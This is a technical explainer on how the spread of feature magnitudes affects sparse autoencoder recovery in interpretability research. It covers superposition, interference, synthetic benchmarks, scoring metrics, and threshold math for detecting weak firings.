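# Feature magnitude distributions and their effect on sparse dictionary recovery

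## What is a feature's magnitude, and how does a sparse dictionary recover it?

A sparse dictionary method represents the internal activity of a neural network as a short list of components, each with an amount. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside such networks, apply these methods mostly to language models, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They hope that each component corresponds to a concept, such as Arabic script or a legal topic, and that its amount reflects how strongly the concept is present.

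When a language model processes a piece of text, each of its layers produces a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called an activation. Single coordinates of that vector, the neurons, rarely match single concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions in the space of activations are a better bet than coordinates. A feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction, and the usual model of an activation x is

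x = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N

Here b is a fixed offset (the bias), each d is a direction of length one, and each c is a magnitude, which is zero or positive. On any one input, nearly all the magnitudes are zero. A feature fires when its magnitude is above zero. Because every direction has length one, the magnitude alone determines how far the feature moves the activation, so a firing at 6 moves it twice as far as a firing at 3.

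For real language models, this is a hypothesis. It is true by construction in *SynthSAEBench*, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from known directions and magnitudes. They acknowledge that some concepts in real networks may not be single directions.

### More features than dimensions

A space of D dimensions has room for at most D mutually perpendicular directions. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features fired often, the networks represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.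 High-dimensional spaces have much more room than a plane, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

The price is interference. Suppose someone reads off feature i by projecting the activation onto its direction:

dᵢ · (x − b) = cᵢ + Σ cⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over every other feature j

The first term is the magnitude we want to recover. The sum is interference from the other active features. Each one contributes its own magnitude multiplied by the overlap between its direction and that of the feature being read. The reading is therefore noisier when the overlapping features have larger magnitudes.

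*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the overlap between any two is −½. If one feature fires alone, the readings for the other two are negative, and setting them to zero gives the right answer whatever the feature's strength. If all three fire equally, they cancel, and no decoder can recover them because the activation is identical to that of an input where nothing fired. If they fire at unequal strengths, the activation preserves only each feature's excess over the weakest.

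When there are more features than dimensions, no arrangement of the feature directions can eliminate the overlap between them. For N unit directions in D dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least N(N − D)/D, a bound that Shi and colleagues take from classical frame theory. When N is much larger than D, the average squared overlap per pair is therefore at least about 1/D.

### Spread and energy

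Feature magnitudes vary in two ways. Within-feature spread is how much a single feature's magnitude varies from one firing to the next. A sarcasm feature, for example, might fire at 1 on a dry aside and at 8 on open mockery. Between-feature spread is how much the typical magnitude varies across features. Sarcasm might average 3, while a marker for the start of a document averages 40. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, puts either kind of spread on a common scale. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include both kinds in their generator by giving each feature its own mean and standard deviation.

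A feature's energy combines how often it fires with how strongly. It is the firing probability p times the mean squared magnitude, which for a feature with mean magnitude μ and coefficient of variation v is

energy = p μ² (1 + v²)

A feature's energy is roughly the squared error that leaving it out adds to a reconstruction. Because energy depends on the squared magnitude, doubling a feature's magnitude raises its energy as much as making it fire four times as often. Similarly, a feature with v = 1 has twice the energy of one that fires equally often at a constant magnitude with the same mean.

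Interference is measured in the same units as feature magnitude. If features fire rarely and independently, and their directions are close to random, the standard deviation s of the interference is about the square root of (total energy / D). The standard SynthSAEBench activations have a typical length of 28 in 768 dimensions, so s is about 1, while typical magnitudes are between 4 and 5.

An example with two features in a plane can show how much the distribution of magnitudes matters. Their directions, d₁ and d₂, are 60 degrees apart, and each feature fires independently some of the time. We keep the directions fixed and the mean magnitude at 1, and vary only the distribution around that mean.

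| Magnitude of a firing | Coefficient of variation | Mean square | Firings below 0.25 | The resulting cloud of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0 | 1 | none | Four points: the origin, d₁, d₂ and d₁ + d₂ |
| Uniform from 0 to 2 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 12.5% | The origin, two line segments of length 2, and the filled rhombus between them |
| Exponential (long-tailed) | 1 | 2 | 22% | The origin, two rays that thin out with distance, and a filled wedge with no outer edge |

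Telling whether feature 1 fired is trivial in the top row. Projected onto d₁, an activation reads at most 0.5 when feature 1 is off and at least 1 when it is on, so any cut-off in between is perfect. In the uniform case feature 2 alone can produce a reading of up to 1, while feature 1 alone can produce anything from 0 to 2, and no cut-off separates the two. The exponential case has no upper limit on the leak at all. (In a plane there is an escape: project onto the line perpendicular to d₂ instead. Once features outnumber dimensions, there is generally no direction perpendicular to all the others.)

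The four points are less helpful for finding the directions. The point d₁ + d₂ is as sharp and isolated as the others, and nothing about its position marks it as a combination, so a dictionary could give it an entry of its own. Its length is √3, about 1.73, so describing it with one dedicated entry takes a total amount of 1.73, while the correct description with two entries takes 2. A method that favors small totals will tend to choose the wrong description. When magnitudes vary, the joint firings fill an area, and one extra direction covers only a single line through it.

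### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Recovering the magnitudes means solving for thousands of unknowns from a vector with fewer entries than unknowns. This is possible only because most of the unknowns are zero, and even then the exact problem is computationally intractable in general. An SAE finds an approximate solution using little compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger solvers partly because it handles very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger solver might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

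The SAE has a hidden layer of units called latents, normally many more than the activation has dimensions. For each latent, the encoder subtracts the bias from the activation, takes a dot product with a learned weight vector w, and adds a learned encoder bias e. The result is the pre-activation:

u = w · (x − b) + e

A nonlinearity then turns u into the latent's activation f. In the simplest design this is a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder multiplies each f by that latent's own unit-length direction, adds everything up and puts the bias back, giving a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss:

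loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty

The original SAE penalty is L1, the sum of all the activations f. The number λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Without the unit-length rule for decoder directions, training could halve the penalty by halving every f and doubling every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

If training succeeds, each decoder direction lines up with some true d, and each f approximates the matching c. For example, if a latent has w = d and e = −1, and its feature fires at 3 with interference of 0.4, the latent outputs 3 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.4. If the feature fires at 0.5 with the same interference, u is −0.1, so the latent outputs zero and misses the feature. The negative bias is meant to keep interference out, but it also subtracts 1 from every firing that gets through.

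Training can partly compensate by lengthening w. With w = 1.5d, and ignoring interference, a firing at 2 comes out as exactly 2, but a firing at 1 comes out as 0.5 and a firing at 4 as 5. A ReLU latent with a non-zero bias can be exact at only one magnitude, which is enough if every firing in the data has the same magnitude.

The common types of SAE differ mainly in the rule that sets latents to zero:

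- ReLU with L1 zeroes negative pre-activations and penalises the sum of the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it partly because L1 pushes every positive activation towards zero.
- BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, applies the limit to a whole batch, so that one input can use more latents than another. After training, a single fixed threshold takes over, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, and an input's result no longer depends on the rest of its batch.
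- JumpReLU passes u through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise outputs zero. Its penalty falls on L0, the number of active latents.
- Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires and how strongly along separate paths, with the L1 penalty on the firing path alone.

How these rules cope with widely varying magnitudes is a question of its own.

### What counts as recovery

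Recovering a feature can mean finding its direction, detecting when it fires, or estimating how strongly it fires. An SAE can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and the standard scores measure different things.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the decoder directions match the true directions. It pairs them one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs. A value of 1 means that every pair lines up perfectly. Its forerunner, from a 2022 post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, uses each true direction's best match in the dictionary without requiring one-to-one pairing. The researchers showed on toy data that a plain L1 autoencoder can recover known directions even when these outnumber the dimensions two to one. Neither score includes f, so the estimated magnitudes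 could be very wrong without changing either score.

The F1 score measures how well a latent's firings match those of its feature, ignoring their magnitude. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the fraction of the feature's firings that the latent catches), so missing a firing of magnitude 0.2 lowers the score as much as missing one of magnitude 20. Gao and colleagues note the same limitation in the precision and recall scores they use to grade explanations of latents. The best SAE on SynthSAEBench reaches an F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the true feature labels average 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most of the information the SAE misses is present in the activations.

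The number of active latents (L0) can also affect direction and timing differently. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that MCC, which measures direction, stays high when L0 is large, while F1, which measures timing, peaks at some L0 and then declines for most types of SAE.

Explained variance is the score that people can compute on a real language model, since it needs no knowledge of the true features:

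explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of the activations)

Explained variance is the only one of the three scores that responds to estimated magnitude, but it combines magnitude with direction and timing, and it weights everything by energy. If an SAE gets every direction right and catches every firing, but reports each magnitude at half its true value, with a bias that corrects the average, its MCC and F1 are both 1 and its explained variance is 0.75.

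In the synthetic-data tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs with similar explained variance recovered very different fractions of the true feature directions. On data with 3,200 true features, a BatchTopK SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions at a cosine above 0.8. On a second data set, where some features fired far more often than others, all four SAE types tested had an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%.

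None of these scores measures strength alone. A direct test on synthetic data is to plot f against c for a latent and its matched feature, using only the firings that the latent detected. Points below the diagonal are underestimates. The plot also shows whether weak firings are recovered less accurately than strong ones, which a single average would hide.

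## What magnitudes do synthetic tests assume, and what do language models show?

Synthetic activations require a rule for how strongly each feature fires. Published tests mostly use simple rules that give every feature the same distribution of magnitudes. In language models, these distributions appear to vary much more between features, but the evidence comes from SAEs, which change the magnitudes they are used to measure.

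### The rules in use

The simplest rule is binary, with c = 1 whenever the feature fires. Board-game testbeds use real networks, but their labels are also binary. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on language models that had learned chess and Othello, and scored the latents against facts about the board, such as whether a knight stands on a given square. The network may well represent the knight more strongly in some positions than in others, but the labels contain no value of c to compare with f.

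In their superposition experiments, Elhage and colleagues drew the magnitude of each active feature uniformly between 0 and 1. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* uses the same rule, multiplying an on-or-off mask by a uniform draw. Its features are correlated and some fire much more often than others, but their magnitudes when active all follow the same distribution.

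Chanin's toy model for studying the choice of L0 uses a narrower distribution of magnitudes, a normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.15. Its 50 features are mutually perpendicular in 100 dimensions, so they don't interfere with each other, and even an unusually weak firing would be easy to read.

Two other tests give feature magnitudes a minimum value. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) take the absolute value of a standard normal draw and add 0.5. Exactly 5 of their 100 features fire on each input. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) add an exponential draw with scale β to a minimum value c_min. Their benchmark, the Linear Representation Bench, has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each firing on 1% of inputs. The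 table of default settings lists neither c_min nor β, so the coefficient of variation of the magnitudes could be anything up to 1.

SynthSAEBench is the only one of these tests that gives each feature its own mean and standard deviation. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's default settings, the means fall linearly from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last. Each standard deviation is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, which averages about 0.58. Each time a feature fires, its magnitude is drawn from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation. Negative draws are set to zero, but they almost never occur at these settings.

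| Magnitude of a firing | Mean | Coefficient of variation within a feature | Firings below a quarter of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: always 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| SynthSAEBench default | 4 to 5 | about 0.13 for a typical feature | almost none |
| Normal, mean 1, deviation 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | almost none |
| Half-normal plus 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.46 | none |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 12.5% |
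| Exponential plus c_min | c_min + β | β / (c_min + β) | none if c_min is at least β/3, otherwise up to 22% |

A test can have a fairly large coefficient of variation and still contain no weak firings, so the last column matters as much as the third. The half-normal rule, for example, has nearly as much spread as the uniform rule, but its floor keeps every firing at or above 39% of the mean.

One default setting in SynthSAEBench widens the spread of magnitudes somewhat. About two thirds of the features belong to a four-level hierarchy, where a child feature (such as a dog breed) can fire only if its parent (dog) does. The generator multiplies the child's magnitude by the parent's magnitude divided by the parent's mean. When independent factors multiply, so do their values of 1 + v², where v is the coefficient of variation. If parent and child both start with v = 0.13, the child's v rises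 to about 0.18. If the scaling compounds through all four levels, v reaches about 0.26 at the bottom, still less than half the figure for the uniform rule.

Between-feature spread is even smaller. SynthSAEBench is the only test in the table where it isn't zero, because in the others all features share one distribution. Its feature means range from 4 to 5, with a coefficient of variation of only about 0.06. Its firing probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, a factor of 800, while the squared means differ by a factor of less than 1.6. Some features therefore have far more energy than others, almost entirely because they fire more often.

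The software's defaults are narrow, but it also accepts exponentially spaced means and arbitrary distributions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran one experiment with much larger standard deviations, and its results bear on whether spread helps or harms recovery.

### Why the magnitudes are so simple

Most of these researchers were studying something other than feature magnitudes. Simon and colleagues wanted to know why some SAEs have many latents that never activate. They suspected a large constant offset in the activations, so they varied the offset and didn't change the magnitudes. Chanin used a toy model to study correlated features and a badly chosen L0. If the magnitudes had also varied widely in either experiment, every failure would have had a second possible explanation.

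A floor also makes scoring easier. Recall counts every missed firing equally, but it is debatable whether missing a firing of magnitude 0.01 is an error. With a minimum of 0.5, the experimenter would want the SAE to catch every firing.

In some theoretical work, the shape of the distribution makes no difference. Tang and colleagues analyze features so rare that they almost always fire alone, and they leave out the bias terms. With a ReLU or TopK encoder, doubling c then doubles the reconstruction, and the squared error at magnitude c is c² times the squared error at magnitude 1. After averaging over firings, each feature's share of the loss depends on its magnitudes only through one number:

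weight = (probability that the feature fires alone) × (its mean squared magnitude)

In this analysis, a feature that always fires at 2 is equivalent to one that fires anywhere from 0 to 3.46, because both have a mean square of 4. This holds only with no bias and no fixed threshold. With a fixed threshold, c determines whether the latent fires at all, so two features with the same mean square can behave very differently.

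Habit may also have influenced the choice of magnitudes. SynthSAEBench extends the Bernoulli–Gaussian model from classical dictionary learning, in which a Bernoulli draw determines whether a feature is active and a Gaussian draw sets its coefficient. The textbook version centers the Gaussian on zero, so the coefficients' absolute values have a coefficient of variation of 0.76, and 16% of them fall below a quarter of their mean. SynthSAEBench keeps the name but centers the Gaussian between 4 and 5, which removes nearly all the weak firings. A reader of the 2022 work that used the uniform rule asked at the time why every feature should have the same scale, and the researchers replied that there was no principled reason.

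The most serious obstacle is that nobody knows the right distribution to copy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they cannot tell how to set quantities such as the number of features or the strength of correlations without knowing a language model's true features. They did match the length of the activation vectors, which can be measured. The benchmark's vectors have a typical length of 28, with a standard deviation of 5, matching layer 10 of the small language model Pythia-160m.

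Length is weak evidence about individual magnitudes. It mostly constrains total energy, which is the number of active features times their mean squared magnitude. SynthSAEBench has 34 features active on an average input. If we replaced its magnitudes with exponential ones averaging 3.4 and let the features fire independently, the typical length would still be 28, with a standard deviation of about 6, close to Pythia's 5. The original and modified data sets would both resemble Pythia in length, even though the coefficient of variation within each feature would have risen from 0.13 to 1.

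### Between features: a few latents carry much of the activity

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the broadest measurement, which covers more than 600 SAEs of seven types, trained on several language models. It defines a latent's total activation magnitude as its average activation over all inputs, including those where it is zero. In the median SAE, 3.3% of latents account for half of the total summed over all latents, 11.8% for three quarters and 26.6% for nine tenths.

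That distribution is very uneven, but it combines how often latents fire with how strongly they fire. A latent's average over all inputs is its firing rate times its mean activation when it fires, so a latent that fires constantly but weakly can have the same average as one that fires rarely but strongly.

Differences in firing frequency alone could produce the headline figure. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, if the latent ranked r by firing frequency fires in proportion to 1/r^0.86, about 3.3% of the latents would carry half of the total magnitude, even if every firing had a magnitude of exactly 1. The same rule does not match the other two figures, because it would need about 22% of latents to reach three quarters of the total and 57% to reach nine tenths. Activity in the measured SAEs falls off faster than this among the less active latents, which could be firing more rarely than the rule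 assumes, more weakly, or both.

Zhang and Wang also measured what fraction of the total activation on a single input comes from a given latent. The ten most frequently firing latents supply 7.8% of it in the median SAE and over 30% in some. In the most extreme case they illustrate, a single latent supplies up to 60% on average. This measure is closer to a comparison of strengths because it compares latents on the same input, but being active more often still raises a latent's share.

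A tighter argument is possible with energy, because no latent can fire on more than 100% of inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measured each latent's mean squared activation over all inputs, which is the latent's version of a feature's energy. They found half of the total in a strikingly small number of latents:

| Language model | Latents holding half of the energy |
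|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 14 to 18 |
| TinyStories-33M | 2 to 3 |
| GPT-2 | 6 to 11 |
| Pythia | 12 to 16 |

If all latents had the same mean squared activation when they fired, a latent could hold at most 1/L0 of the energy, and only by firing on every input. Three latents could hold half only if L0 were 6 or less, and SAEs usually have a larger L0. At an L0 of 32, even if the top three latents in the TinyStories-33M row fired on every input, they would need a mean squared activation almost ten times that of the others, or about three times the root-mean-square activation.

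At the same L0, the case is weaker for the other models. Again assuming that the leading latents never switch off, the GPT-2 figures would require them to be 1.4 to 2.1 times as strong as the rest. In Pythia, 16 latents of ordinary strength could hold half of the energy if they fired on every input. Most latents are inactive on most inputs, so the true differences in strength are probably larger than these minimums. How much larger depends on firing rates, which can't be determined from the energy figures alone.

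Some of the strongest latents may not represent concepts in the usual sense. Activations often have a non-zero average, and latents have to represent it if the SAE's bias does not remove it. Simon and colleagues show that when this average is large compared with the variation between tokens, latents whose encoder weights align with it fire on every input at the start of training. A latent that kept encoding the average would have high energy but almost no spread, so it would increase between-feature spread without changing within-feature spread. The problem is much worse in some biological models than in GPT-2, where the average is smaller than the variation. A few tokens with extremely large activations, known as massive activations, can also distort an energy average.

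Gao and colleagues already noted in 2024 that some latents are much more important than others. The more recent figures make it hard to defend a benchmark in which every feature has nearly the same typical strength. A between-feature coefficient of variation of 0.06 is almost certainly too low for at least some language models, though nobody has established what the right value is.

### Within a feature: long tails and more than one peak

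The published evidence is indirect. A direct measurement would compute the coefficient of variation of each latent's activations on the inputs where it fires, for thousands of latents. The results could then be compared with the table of synthetic rules.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports activations in the open model Gemma-3-12B with a mean of 416.5, a median of 26.2 and a 90th percentile of 1,366.8. Activation scales differ between models, so the gap between mean and median is more informative than the absolute values. The standard deviation of any distribution is at least as large as that gap, so here it is at least 390, and the coefficient of variation is at least 0.94. This is far above the value for the uniform rule and close to or above the value for an exponential.

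The figures are good evidence of a long tail somewhere in Gemma's activations, but they do not show whether the tail lies within features or between them, so 0.94 can't be taken as the spread of a typical feature. If the summary pools several latents, a mix of weak and strong ones could produce the same three numbers even if each latent always fired at its own fixed strength. Ma and colleagues were also looking for latents that respond to reasoning, so they kept only a latent's highest activation in each text and picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other writing. If the figures were computed on that basis, they describe the strongest firings of an unusual group of latents.

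Gao and colleagues observed in 2024 that some latents have multi-modal activations, meaning that a histogram of one latent's activations has two or more peaks. This finding is more clearly about single latents. None of the synthetic rules above can produce multiple peaks, and the coefficient of variation does not reveal them. If half of a latent's firings are near 1 and half are near 5, the coefficient is about 0.67, not much more than for a uniform distribution, although hardly any firings are close to the mean of 3.

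Two peaks can arise in at least two ways. A single feature might have two typical strengths, for example one when a topic is mentioned in passing and another when it is the subject of the sentence. This would be within-feature spread. Alternatively, the latent might respond to two different features, one stronger than the other, which would be a failure to separate them. A histogram looks the same in both cases.

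Some evidence suggests that different activation levels of a latent carry meaning. Most automated tests of a latent's explanation check only whether the latent fires. Zhang and Wang instead had a language model use the explanation to rank inputs by how strongly the latent responds. The ranking was entirely correct between 42% and 70% of the time, depending on the family of SAEs and on how dominant the latents were. Random guessing would correctly order three or more inputs at most one time in six. The result is only suggestive, because some of the inputs may not have activated the latent at all, in which case part of the success came from detecting whether the latent fires.

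### What an SAE does to the magnitudes it reports

Every measurement above uses a latent's activation f in place of the true magnitude c. The encoder's cut-off and bias, along with interference, make f differ from c and distort the measured spread of magnitudes in different directions.

If a feature's magnitudes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, their coefficient of variation is also 1. Without interference, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 misses 39% of the feature's firings and passes the rest through unchanged. The surviving activations have a mean of 1.5 and a coefficient of variation of 0.67, so the feature looks stronger and more consistent than it is.

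A ReLU latent with a bias of −0.5 misses the same 39% of firings and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. In an exponential distribution, the amount by which values exceed any cut-off follows the same exponential distribution. The latent's nonzero activations therefore have a mean of 1 and a coefficient of variation of 1, exactly like the true magnitudes, so neither the missing firings nor the subtraction can be detected from their histogram.

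For features that rarely fire weakly, the subtraction exaggerates the spread relative to the mean, because it lowers the mean without changing the standard deviation. Lengthening the encoder vector does not correct this. For a feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the latent from the earlier example (w = 1.5d, bias −1) has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 0.75, which raises the coefficient of variation from 0.25 to 0.375. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty can have a similar effect.

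Interference makes a feature's magnitude appear to vary more than it does. On SynthSAEBench, the interference has a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 0.58 for a typical feature's own magnitude. If a latent projects the activation onto the feature's direction, its output has a standard deviation of about 1.16. A feature with a true coefficient of variation of 0.13 would then appear to have one of 0.26, and a binary feature would also appear to vary.

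There is also direct evidence that the choice of SAE affects the result. Zhang and Wang found that activity is most concentrated in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of latents to each reconstruct the activation on their own, and least concentrated in Gated SAEs. The Gated SAEs in their collection were barely sparse, with a median of 1,383 latents active at once. Among ReLU SAEs, the ten most frequent latents accounted for a larger share of the activation in SAEs with fewer active latents, with correlations above 0.85 in most of the model families. Training a sparser SAE on a language model does not change the model's magnitudes, so part of what these studies measure must come from the SAE.

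Copying the distribution of an SAE's activations to make synthetic data more realistic would therefore be risky. An exponential feature seen through a hard threshold looks exactly like a feature from the Linear Representation Bench with c_min equal to the threshold. A generator fitted to those activations would leave out the weak firings that the SAE missed, so the same SAE would appear to miss very little when tested on the new data.

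## How strong must a firing be to be detected?

Weak firings are hard to detect because interference produces readings of the same size. The simplest possible latent has encoder weights equal to its feature's true direction. Its pre-activation u is the firing's magnitude c plus interference, and the latent counts as active when u exceeds its detection threshold. On data like SynthSAEBench, where typical firings have magnitudes between 4 and 5, such a latent misses most firings below about 3.

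### The size of the interference

The first section put s, the standard deviation of the interference, at about 1 for SynthSAEBench. To see why, recall that every other active feature j adds cⱼ(d · dⱼ) to the reading. The overlap between two random directions in D dimensions averages zero, and its square averages 1/D. Contributions from different features are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, so their squares add:

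s² ≈ (sum of cⱼ² over the other active features) / D ≈ ‖x − b‖² / D

The second step works because Pythagoras' theorem roughly holds for nearly perpendicular components. So s is about the length of the activation divided by the square root of the dimension.

For the benchmark, 28/√768 is 1.01. An average input has 34 firings with a typical magnitude of 4.8, and a typical overlap is 0.036, so each firing shifts the reading by about 0.17. Multiplying by √34 to combine these shifts also gives 1.01.

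The benchmark's generator pushes its directions apart before using them, but this lowers s by at most about 2%. By the frame-theory bound from the first section, the average squared overlap among 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions cannot be more than 5% below 1/D. Changing the dimension has a much larger effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied it from 256 to 1,536, which by this formula lowers s from 1.75 to 0.71. Explained variance was worse in the smaller spaces for every type of SAE except Matching Pursuit.

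The figure of 1 is an average over inputs. Activation lengths in the benchmark have a standard deviation of 5, so s is about 0.8 on a fairly short activation (length 23) and 1.2 on a fairly long one (length 33).

The calculations below also treat interference as normally distributed, which is reasonable when it is the sum of many small contributions. A single very strong feature breaks this assumption. A document-start marker firing at 40 would shift a typical latent's reading by about 1.4. If the marker overlapped with the latent's feature by 0.15, the average for a SynthSAEBench feature and its nearest neighbor, the shift would be 6, which is larger than most real firings in the benchmark.

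### False alarms and misses

If s is exactly 1 and every latent has a threshold of 3, interference alone exceeds the threshold about once in 740 readings. An SAE with 4,096 latents, the width that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for the benchmark, would produce about 5.5 false alarms per input, compared with 34 true firings. At a threshold of 4, it would produce 0.13 false alarms per input.

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 greatly reduces recall. At a threshold of 3, a latent detects 98% of firings at magnitude 5 and 84% at magnitude 4. At a threshold of 4, those figures drop to 84% and 50%.

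A firing of magnitude 1 is rarely detected at either setting. It passes a threshold of 3 only if interference adds at least 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. At a threshold of 4, the chance is about 0.14%. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch half of these firings, but about 650 idle latents would also activate with every input.

False alarms also occur mostly on long activations. At a threshold of 3, an input of length 33 produces about 24 false alarms, and an input of length 23 produces fewer than one on average.

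### The best threshold for a single magnitude

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of inputs, always at magnitude m. A reading of u is more likely to come from a firing than from interference alone when

p · exp(−(u − m)² / 2s²) > (1 − p) · exp(−u² / 2s²)

After taking logarithms, the u² terms cancel, which leaves

u > m/2 + (s²/m) · ln((1 − p)/p)

The right-hand side is the threshold that gives the fewest errors, counting misses and false alarms equally. Its first term is the midpoint between "off" and "on". The second term raises the threshold for rare features, because a feature that is nearly always off has more opportunities for false alarms.

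The same formula appears in statistics. In *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015) studied the case where magnitudes are known only to be at least m. They proved that no rule applied to each reading separately has a lower worst-case error. Their proof also covers correlated errors, which matters here because one strong feature disturbs many latents at once.

On SynthSAEBench, the best threshold is 2.6 for the most frequent feature (p = 0.4, m = 5) and 3.9 for the rarest (p = 0.0005, m = 4). For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, the best threshold falls from 3.4 at m = 5 to 3.0 at m = 3, but then rises to 5.1 at m = 1. At m = 1, almost any activity from that latent would be a false alarm, so the best threshold is so high that the feature effectively goes undetected.

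The turning point comes where the best threshold equals the magnitude itself:

m = s · √(2 ln((1 − p)/p))

Below this magnitude, even the best threshold misses more than half of the firings. The limit is higher for rarer features. With s = 1, it is 2.1 for a feature that fires on 10% of inputs, 3.0 for one that fires on 1%, and 3.9 for one that fires on 0.05%.

### Why no single threshold fits a wide spread

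A real feature presumably fires at varying magnitudes, but a latent applies the same threshold to all of its firings. This table shows the fraction of firings a latent detects when s = 1. The last column gives the best threshold for a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, always at the given magnitude.

| Magnitude | Caught at threshold 2 | Caught at threshold 3 | Caught at threshold 4 | Best threshold for this magnitude alone |
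|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 2.3% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 16% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 50% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 84% | 3.4 |
| 8 | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all | 4.6 |
| False alarms per input, 4,096 latents | 93 | 5.5 | 0.13 | |

Recall rises with magnitude along an S-shaped curve centered on the threshold. Recall is 16% at one s below the threshold and 84% at one s above. Moving the threshold shifts the curve left or right, but only reducing interference makes it steeper.

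The problem is hard to see in SynthSAEBench because nearly all its firings lie on the upper part of the curve. The previous section described a variant with exponential magnitudes averaging 3.4, whose activations have the same typical length, so s is still about 1. For a feature that fires on 1% of inputs, the best threshold only rises from 3.3 to 3.4, but recall at that threshold drops from about 86% to 38%, and F1 from about 0.90 to 0.54. The missed firings carry only about 9% of the feature's energy, so explained variance would fall much less than F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the same explanation for the lower F1 scores they saw when they widened the benchmark's magnitude distribution.

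In that variant, the mean magnitude fell as the spread rose, which kept the total energy constant. If the mean stayed the same while every feature's coefficient of variation rose from 0 to 1, total energy would double and s would rise by a factor of 1.4. Every threshold would then need to be higher, and more of the firings would be weak.

Spread between features causes a milder problem if all latents share one threshold. A feature that always fires at 40 is easy to detect with any threshold between about 5 and 35. A shared threshold of 3.3 produces some avoidable false alarms for this feature, about one for every 20 true firings if it fires on 1% of inputs. The same threshold would miss 90% of the firings of a feature that always fires at 2, and no other threshold would detect that feature well.

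### The threshold each method implies

SAE training minimizes the loss, not detection errors, and the threshold is a by-product. The easiest case to solve has perpendicular directions and no interference, because u then equals c and the loss splits into a separate problem for each feature.

With an L1 penalty, the cost of representing a firing of magnitude c by an activation f is

(c − f)² + λf

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = c − λ/2. If c is below λ/2, this value is negative, so the best available activation is zero. The threshold is therefore λ/2, and a ReLU latent with w = d and a bias of −λ/2 computes this activation exactly. The penalty also reduces every firing above the threshold by λ/2.

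With an L0 penalty, keeping the firing at its full magnitude c adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds c². Keeping it gives a lower loss when c exceeds √λ. A threshold of 3 requires λ = 6 under L1 but λ = 9 under L0.

JumpReLU learns a threshold τ for each latent. If we raise τ slightly, the latent drops the firings just above it. Each dropped firing adds τ² to the squared error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λ, so the loss is lowest at τ = √λ. When features are perpendicular, this optimum is the same for every latent, however often or strongly its feature fires, so learning separate thresholds has no benefit. Separate thresholds can help when features interfere, since the best thresholds for detection on SynthSAEBench range from 2.6 to 3.9.

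TopK keeps the k largest readings on each input, so whether a firing survives depends on the other readings rather than on a fixed threshold. With k = 2, a firing of 3 is dropped if two other features fire at 5 and 6. If no other feature fires, TopK keeps the firing of 3, but it also keeps the largest interference reading, because it always keeps two. On SynthSAEBench, five or six idle latents typically read above 3, so a firing of 3 competes with them as well as with other firings.

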